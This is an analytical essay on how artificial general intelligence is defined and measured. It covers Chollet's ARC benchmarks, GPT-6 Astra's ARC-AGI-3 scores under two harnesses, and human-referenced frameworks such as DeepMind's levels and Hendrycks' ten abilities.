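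It seems right that bad luck, like that of the player shot over the thirteenth banknote, should not make an agent unintelligent. But Wang's definition is harder to apply from the outside, because an agent that keeps failing might be adapting as well as anything could, or it might be adapting badly. To find out, we would have to examine its methods or move it to an environment where success is possible. The slope can also mislead us, since it is flat both for a system that has learned everything there is to learn and for one that never learned.

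### When does a language model's experience begin?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula or Legg and Hutter's exactly. It is also unclear how to apply Chollet's formula to models trained on much of the internet. If we test one on a new game, we could count all its earlier training as experience, or we could start with the finished model and count what it knows as priors. The choice matters a lot because P has a maximum and E does not. In the example above, the slow learner's 50,000 bits add 50 to the denominator if we count them as experience, but at most 1 if we count them as priors.

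In practice we can't measure either quantity, since nobody knows how much of an enormous body of text is relevant to a particular game. Chollet thought it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommended listing systems' priors and comparing only systems whose priors are similar. This may work for two people, but a person and a language model start a new game with very different knowledge. They also learn differently, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* warns that "learn well" can mean different things for humans and machines.

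### Human priors and the ARC puzzles

Chollet tried to get around the problem by designing tasks that require only the knowledge humans are thought to have at birth. He drew on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology according to which we start out with assumptions about objects (which persist and move as wholes), agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. A test could rely on these assumptions, but not on language, arrows, or knowledge of cats and dogs.

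The measure is therefore relative to humans, because it assumes human priors and because human interests determine ω, which can be zero for tasks that play no part in human life. Chollet accepts this, partly because he considers human intelligence specialised too, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale. Their scale also depends on a choice, namely which reference machine to use. A system without human priors may do badly on Chollet's test even if it learns well from its own starting point.

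Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), had 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers could not solve them in advance. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because anyone who reverse-engineered a puzzle generator could solve everything it produced.

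Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the hopes researchers once had for chess. He also admitted that he had not shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry, that the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

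### What happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019, Chollet knew of no machine learning method that could make substantial progress on ARC. ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles in the same format, followed in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that at least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles without training. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent, at $0.20 per puzzle. By early 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a system that combined different models had reached 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at $11.40 per puzzle, and 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at $38.90 per puzzle.

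Some of this skill came from extra training data, as Chollet had described. The winners of the 2025 competition generated more than 100,000 artificial puzzles for training, although he had designed ARC to make this difficult. Computing power also helped. The company Poetiq wrote software that had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Chollet's formula leaves out computation, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats cost per task as a key measure of efficiency.

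Prior exposure to ARC may have helped as well. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour scheme. Chollet and colleagues infer that its training data included a lot of ARC material, though they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. Keeping test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising them, but a model trained heavily on the public puzzles still has an advantage if the private ones are similar. Chollet and colleagues still credit reasoning models with some real ability to adapt to new tasks.

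CompressARC, a much smaller program with 76,000 parameters, learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, in about 20 minutes each on a single graphics card. Its design may include helpful assumptions, but it uses far less experience than a language model, so it might be the more efficient learner on these puzzles despite its much lower score. Few people would call it more intelligent, and Chollet's formula need not give it a higher rating if the scope includes many tasks besides grid puzzles.

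Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that engineering could close most of the remaining gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would require new ideas. They designed ARC-AGI-3 to compare the efficiency of humans and machines directly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96 per cent of levels.

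## GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that come without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, no leading AI model scored even 1 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set of supporting software and 99.9 per cent with another. How we interpret these scores depends partly on whether we count the supporting software as part of the agent.

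### The games

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). AI models are told that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not how to win. In one game, the player has to turn a container and use it to paint a copy of a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

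The designers tried to exclude anything a player could have learned elsewhere. Like Chollet's puzzles, the games require only what people are thought to know from birth. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of everyday things, and green doesn't mean "go". People made every game by hand and had a test for whether two games were really different. If a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

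ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so an agent that relied on some regularity of the public games should do badly on the hidden ones. In XLand, by contrast, the test worlds shared the regularities of the training worlds.

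### How people did

ARC Prize tested its candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The statement "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is true of people as a group, but not of the typical person. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games show that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

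In *momom2's Shortform*, an online critic calls the comparison of humans with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. That seems too strong, since ARC Prize published its rules and had a good reason to check that every game was solvable. But comparing a human score of 100 per cent with an AI score of a fraction of 1 per cent did exaggerate the gap, because the human figure was not an average.

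ARC Prize scores an AI model by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but changed this in April because a lucky early choice could set a standard that later players had little chance of matching. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so on hard levels it describes the better players.

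### How the scoring works

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent. At 100 actions it would score 4 per cent, and the test would end there because ARC Prize allows five times the human number of actions. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which is capped so that an agent that finds a two-action shortcut by luck can't make up for failures elsewhere. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes before each one.

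Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. An agent that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47 per cent.

The overall score is the average of the scores for all the games, not the percentage of games solved. An agent that finished every game but took 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 62.7 per cent.

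### The scores before September

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50 per cent after the change to the baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by those two models, which did no better. It finds that they often noticed what an action did without seeing what it was for. By its sixth step in the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found out how to turn the container and how to pour, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

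The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as a version of Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it failed because it still held that mistaken belief.

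Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put the next record at about 1.5 per cent. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent on 24 July.

Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that its models' low scores were largely due to the harness, the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in private before it replies. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

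OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One retains the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the same games.

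The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. These scores don't show that Sol was better, because Sol's comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder hidden ones. Sol's own two scores can be compared with each other, since only the settings changed.

### Astra's two results

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize reported results on the 55 semi-private games with both kinds of harness, which its testing policy calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models. It carries forward any notes the model writes in its replies, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

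ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it should reason (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
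| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with this harness and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The gain in the bottom row is puzzling, because a model that isn't reasoning in private should have little private reasoning to retain. Much of that gain may come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

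The more successful runs also cost less, perhaps because Astra didn't have to work out each game again at every move. But the 99.9 per cent run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, compares Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's own harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored around 30 per cent with OpenAI's harness. By these figures, Astra still greatly outperforms Sol, released two months earlier, when both models use the same harness, but the gap is much smaller than in the announcement.

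### How Astra played

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

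Astra's notes show some of this understanding. For each game, it devised a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a planned sequence of changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. In another, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Other models had taken similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's much more precise. Opus 4.7 had known what two controls did but could not plan how to use them, whereas Astra's notes consisted largely of such plans.

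The comparison with people, however, covers only efficiency in moves. ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, not for saving moves, and a person may find it quicker to try something than to think it through. Models didn't know how ARC Prize would score them either, but they could reason at length before every move without lowering their score. The comparison also leaves out everything learned before the first move. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, in its largest training run so far. Astra learned each game quickly, but it started with a great deal of knowledge.

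We also can't tell how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. Training on generated imitations of them could have prepared it, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes happened with the two earlier sets of puzzles. OpenAI says its changes to the harness did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but we still don't know what the training included. Making the hidden games unlike the public ones reduces the risk of such preparation but doesn't eliminate it.

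### Which parts belong to the agent

The scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent are both for a model together with a memory, and the two harnesses differ in what that memory contains. The model could not learn one of these games without any memory because, like DeepMind's AdA, it plays with fixed parameters. If it received only the current picture, it would be starting the game afresh on every move.

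The systems that scored 99.9 per cent and 62.7 per cent were both assembled. TNW concludes that "the thing that scored 99.9% is an assembled system", while the thing on sale is a model. But TNW also notes that any developer can use the settings, so the better system is not hard to buy.

Still, we can't credit an agent with whatever its harness contains. To make this point, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, much like a small version of Block's table. Other harnesses contain strategies rather than moves. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but left it at zero on another. Such a harness may help only on games that fit its builders' ideas. According to TNW,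 a harness built by Nvidia enabled Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, to clear every level.

It is reasonable to assign credit for knowledge of a game according to where that knowledge came from. If people put it into the harness, they get the credit, as the programmers of Block's machine did. Knowledge that the agent acquired by playing is the agent's own, wherever the system stores it. By this rule, Astra's retained reasoning and summaries are its own, because they contain only what Astra observed and worked out.

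ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model make its own tools by writing and running programs. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that goes further, storing memories, writing reusable skills and revising its own prompt as it plays. Counting only the original model would leave out much of what such a system had learned.

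The rule doesn't make every comparison fair, though. ARC Prize's human testers had no programming tools, or even a scratch pad, so the organization treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. With a computer, the testers might also have needed fewer moves.

### The case for each harness

*ARC-AGI-3* originally ruled out harnesses for official scores because future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding". ARC Prize wanted to test models as it tested people, who started out knowing nothing about the games. If a harness helped too much, the score would measure the intelligence of whoever built the harness.

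This is a good argument against the Duke harness, but a weak one against retained reasoning, which isn't specific to any task. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted this distinction in July, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that different companies' models would then run under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

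ARC Prize now publishes both results. It argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games when it has to decide for itself what to write down, and that a shared interface allows a direct comparison between companies. Anyone can also read the notes, whereas the state the Provider Adapter keeps is hidden even from ARC Prize.

But a shared interface doesn't affect every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning tests them under a condition they weren't built for and that their users don't have to encounter. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that humans and AI received identical information, which is true of the instructions but not of what each could remember from one move to the next.

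The Provider Adapter therefore seems the better test of whether a machine can learn new games as well as people do, since no person had to play without remembering earlier thoughts. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing Astra with earlier models or with those of other companies. Astra may have scored lower with this harness because its notes left out things it later needed. But the prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* says only that a model's whole reply will carry over, and doesn't mention that its private reasoning will be lost.

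### The verdicts

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test could no longer measure improvement. The announcement quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Provider Adapter results support both statements. Greg Brockman went further when he ended the briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reports, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

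ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal and an end. The real world is more complex and open-ended. According to TNW, Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Chollet reviewed the report on Astra before publication. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he told Fast Company in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

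When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in a three-word post that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. That was true of the post, but ARC Prize has published both a definition and a large amount of evidence. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write a definition of AGI and then argued from a more demanding list of requirements.

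### Did ARC Prize change its standard?

Some of ARC Prize's own statements suggest that Astra should count as AGI. An ARC Prize page about interactive games says that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when an artificial system matches human efficiency at learning. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* opens by claiming that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was meant to measure this, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* says that a system beats the benchmark by matching human efficiency on the hidden games. Astra did so, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI.

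However, ARC Prize had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", as its report on Astra points out. A summary of a talk by Chollet, *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), makes the same point about the whole series of tests. When ARC Prize previewed the games in 2025, it wrote of the gap between humans and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", as quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. This means that failing the test rules out AGI, but it does not follow that passing establishes it.

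The definition of AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* fits this reading: the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra has learned one kind of skill as efficiently as humans, measured in actions. It could match people on every game and still learn to run a kitchen or manage a dispute far more slowly than they do. So ARC Prize has kept to its definition, though some of its slogans were careless, and people who took them literally could reasonably feel that it had changed its position.

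A drawback of this definition is that no finite set of tests can show that a system can acquire *any* human skill, so ARC Prize can always ask for another test. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is a moving target and requires new versions of the test. Making new versions is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it leaves open how many kinds of test a system would have to pass before we should accept that the gap has closed.

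ARC-AGI-3 can no longer help much with that question, because other models have caught up. *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on 17 November. It doesn't state which harness each used, but it gives 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, so these scores probably don't come from the Standard harness. Some smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but only 2.55 per cent on the games, so skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to the games by itself.

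ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test whether systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. Until now it has kept only tasks that ordinary people can do without training, in line with its definition. If the new tests required inventions that few people could come up with, ARC Prize would have changed its standard, because a machine that failed them might still learn as well as most humans.

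## Definitions that take human beings as the standard

ARC Prize defines AGI by what a human being can learn, but its games cover only one kind of skill. Other researchers have tried to list the full range of human abilities and compare machines with people across it. Legg and Hutter have to weigh every computable environment, but these researchers need only tasks that people perform. They still have to decide which people to compare machines with, and what to conclude about a machine that is far better than those people at some tasks and far worse at others.

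### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. The rows measure performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns measure generality, which is the range of tasks at which the system performs that well. The examples below are theirs, from September 2023.

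| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
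| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris and colleagues judged that it did this better than the world's top scientists. They therefore give it their highest level of performance, but they place it in the narrow column of their table because it does nothing else. They define superintelligence as the same level of performance in the general column, where they list no system.

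To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as Emerging overall. A general system must also be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it does not need physical skills. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI". Genewein and colleagues also use "AGI" for this level, and expect that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many tasks.

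"Competent" is a higher standard than it sounds, because the percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. English writing, for example, is judged against that of literate, fluent adults. Suppose a benchmark had 100 tasks, including tax law, medical diagnosis and translation from Finnish. Most people would fall far below the median practitioner on most of them, so perhaps no individual human would qualify as a Competent general intelligence. Yet Morris and colleagues regard people as generally intelligent despite their uneven performance. Unless their benchmark were limited to common skills, reaching the Competent level would require more than any one person can do.

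They don't always apply the rule themselves. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, which compares it with people in general rather than with skilled artists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or benchmarks.

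This grid has only two settings for generality, so a system that could do a quarter of what people do has no obvious place on it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead divides generality into several levels. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent.

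### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a co-author, as is Gary Marcus, who later objected to Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis for most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and seeing which results tended to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten after leaving out six, including smell, touch and movement. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a total of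 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people. To test long-term storage, a tester might ask the system to recall a grocery list from earlier in the day, or the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage. It also lost points for inventing facts when recalling what it knew, and for being slow at tasks such as drawing circles with a mouse.

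Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of categories also affects the weights. Long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total because storing and retrieving memories count as separate abilities. The total measures how much of the human range a system covers, but it doesn't measure how far the system exceeds that range, because the points stop at the level of the educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would score no higher in that category.

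These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-5 scored zero on a test of adaptation worth one point, in which the player has to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the hidden rules of whole games, so it would probably do better on this test. But those games don't test whether a model can remember something for a week.

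Whether a model's notes count as memory again depends on where the agent ends and the harness begins. Hendrycks and colleagues call using very long inputs in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", which hides a weakness without removing it. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept that a model's apparent intelligence will then depend on its harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. If a system's notes let it recall last week's film as well as a person does, it seems fair to give it the points. The objection about tasks that take days or weeks is a reason to run longer tests, which would show whether the notes were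 enough.

### How an average can hide a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system that scored 100 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would still average 90 per cent overall. If the missing ability were long-term storage, the system would have a form of amnesia that the overall score would not show, so they recommend reporting the scores for all ten abilities alongside it.

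Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, mathematicians define a family of averages,

M_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, which is zero if any score is zero.

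| Scores on ten abilities | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on all ten | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 on nine and 10 on one | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| 100 on nine and 0 on one | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with ordinary averages of 27 and 58. (He gives GPT-5 one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues do.)

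The figure of 24 is uncertain because it depends on how Fourati treats GPT-5's score of zero for memory. He replaces the zero with a tiny number so that it doesn't remove much of the overall score, which gives a geometric mean of 16. Using 1 per cent instead would have given about 39, though no memory test could distinguish 1 per cent from the number he used. Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version. This is weak support, since there is no reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should match an average of ten abilities.

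Averages that heavily penalize low scores also give odd results for people. A blind mathematician would score zero for vision and therefore zero on the geometric mean, but nobody doubts that she is generally intelligent. She can use touch and hearing to learn what others learn by sight. Fourati is right that some weaknesses limit everything else a system does, but we have to identify them by looking at what the system can do in practice, because a formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't distinguish them from other weaknesses.

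Burnell and colleagues give a system a percentile on each of ten faculties instead of a single score. The faculties, from their own list, include attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking, and the percentiles compare the system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They illustrate the method with imaginary systems and give no results for real ones. They write that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", but most people would also be below the median on at least one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it must still be below half. A machine could therefore have such a weakness and be no more uneven in its abilities than its users.

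### Are people general?

These proposals assume that human beings are generally intelligent. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. They note that Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever but that ordinary computers now beat him easily, and conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

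Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by how they fail:

- Some are not feasible, because no system with finite resources could satisfy them. They put Legg and Hutter's definition here, along with that of Morris and colleagues.
- Others are not consistent, because they call something "general" that covers only human tasks. This group includes Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues.
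- OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess this, since the list of tasks keeps growing.

The charge of infeasibility seems misplaced. Legg and Hutter rank agents without requiring any of them to do well everywhere. Morris and colleagues ask for competence at most of the cognitive tasks people do, which is a large but limited set. The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" must mean "unlimited", and we rarely use the word that way (a general store, for example, doesn't sell everything).

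In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and could also do useful things we can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Like Chollet's proposal, this has the attraction that developers can't pass by preparing for a known list of tasks. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and test the system on enough of them, so the definition is open to much the same objection as OpenAI's.

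LeCun had already publicly disputed that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are "in fact extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues report the exchange, in which Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

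Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Suppose 60 switches control a lamp according to some rule. There are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways to set the switches, and if the rule has no pattern, the only way to know it is to remember whether the lamp is on for each setting. The brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Even if each connection stored several bits, the brain could not store one such rule.

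But a rule without any pattern is hardly a fair test of intelligence, since no learner could do better than memorise it. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't help much either, because with those resources even a crude program that tried every possible rule might count as general. We therefore could not use this standard to identify what is special about brains.

A better reply is that generality comes in degrees. People can handle only a small fraction of all conceivable problems, but a chess program can handle far fewer. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe humans as able to learn a wide range of things quickly. Once both sides accept this, they disagree mostly about whether "general" is a good word for that ability.

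### Weak but general

The argument about Carlsen also mixes up how well an agent does with how widely its ability extends. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues proposed measuring the two separately. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve measures the agent's capability, and the more sharply the curve falls, the more general the agent is. A fully general agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty, which may be low, and fails at every harder one.

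Suppose there are ten fields, each with ten tasks graded from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). A weak agent solves the three easiest tasks in every field. A strong agent solves every task in four fields and none in the other six.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Success at difficulties 1 to 3 | 100% | 40% |
| Success at difficulties 4 to 10 | 0% | 40% |
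| Fields in which it can do anything | 10 | 4 |

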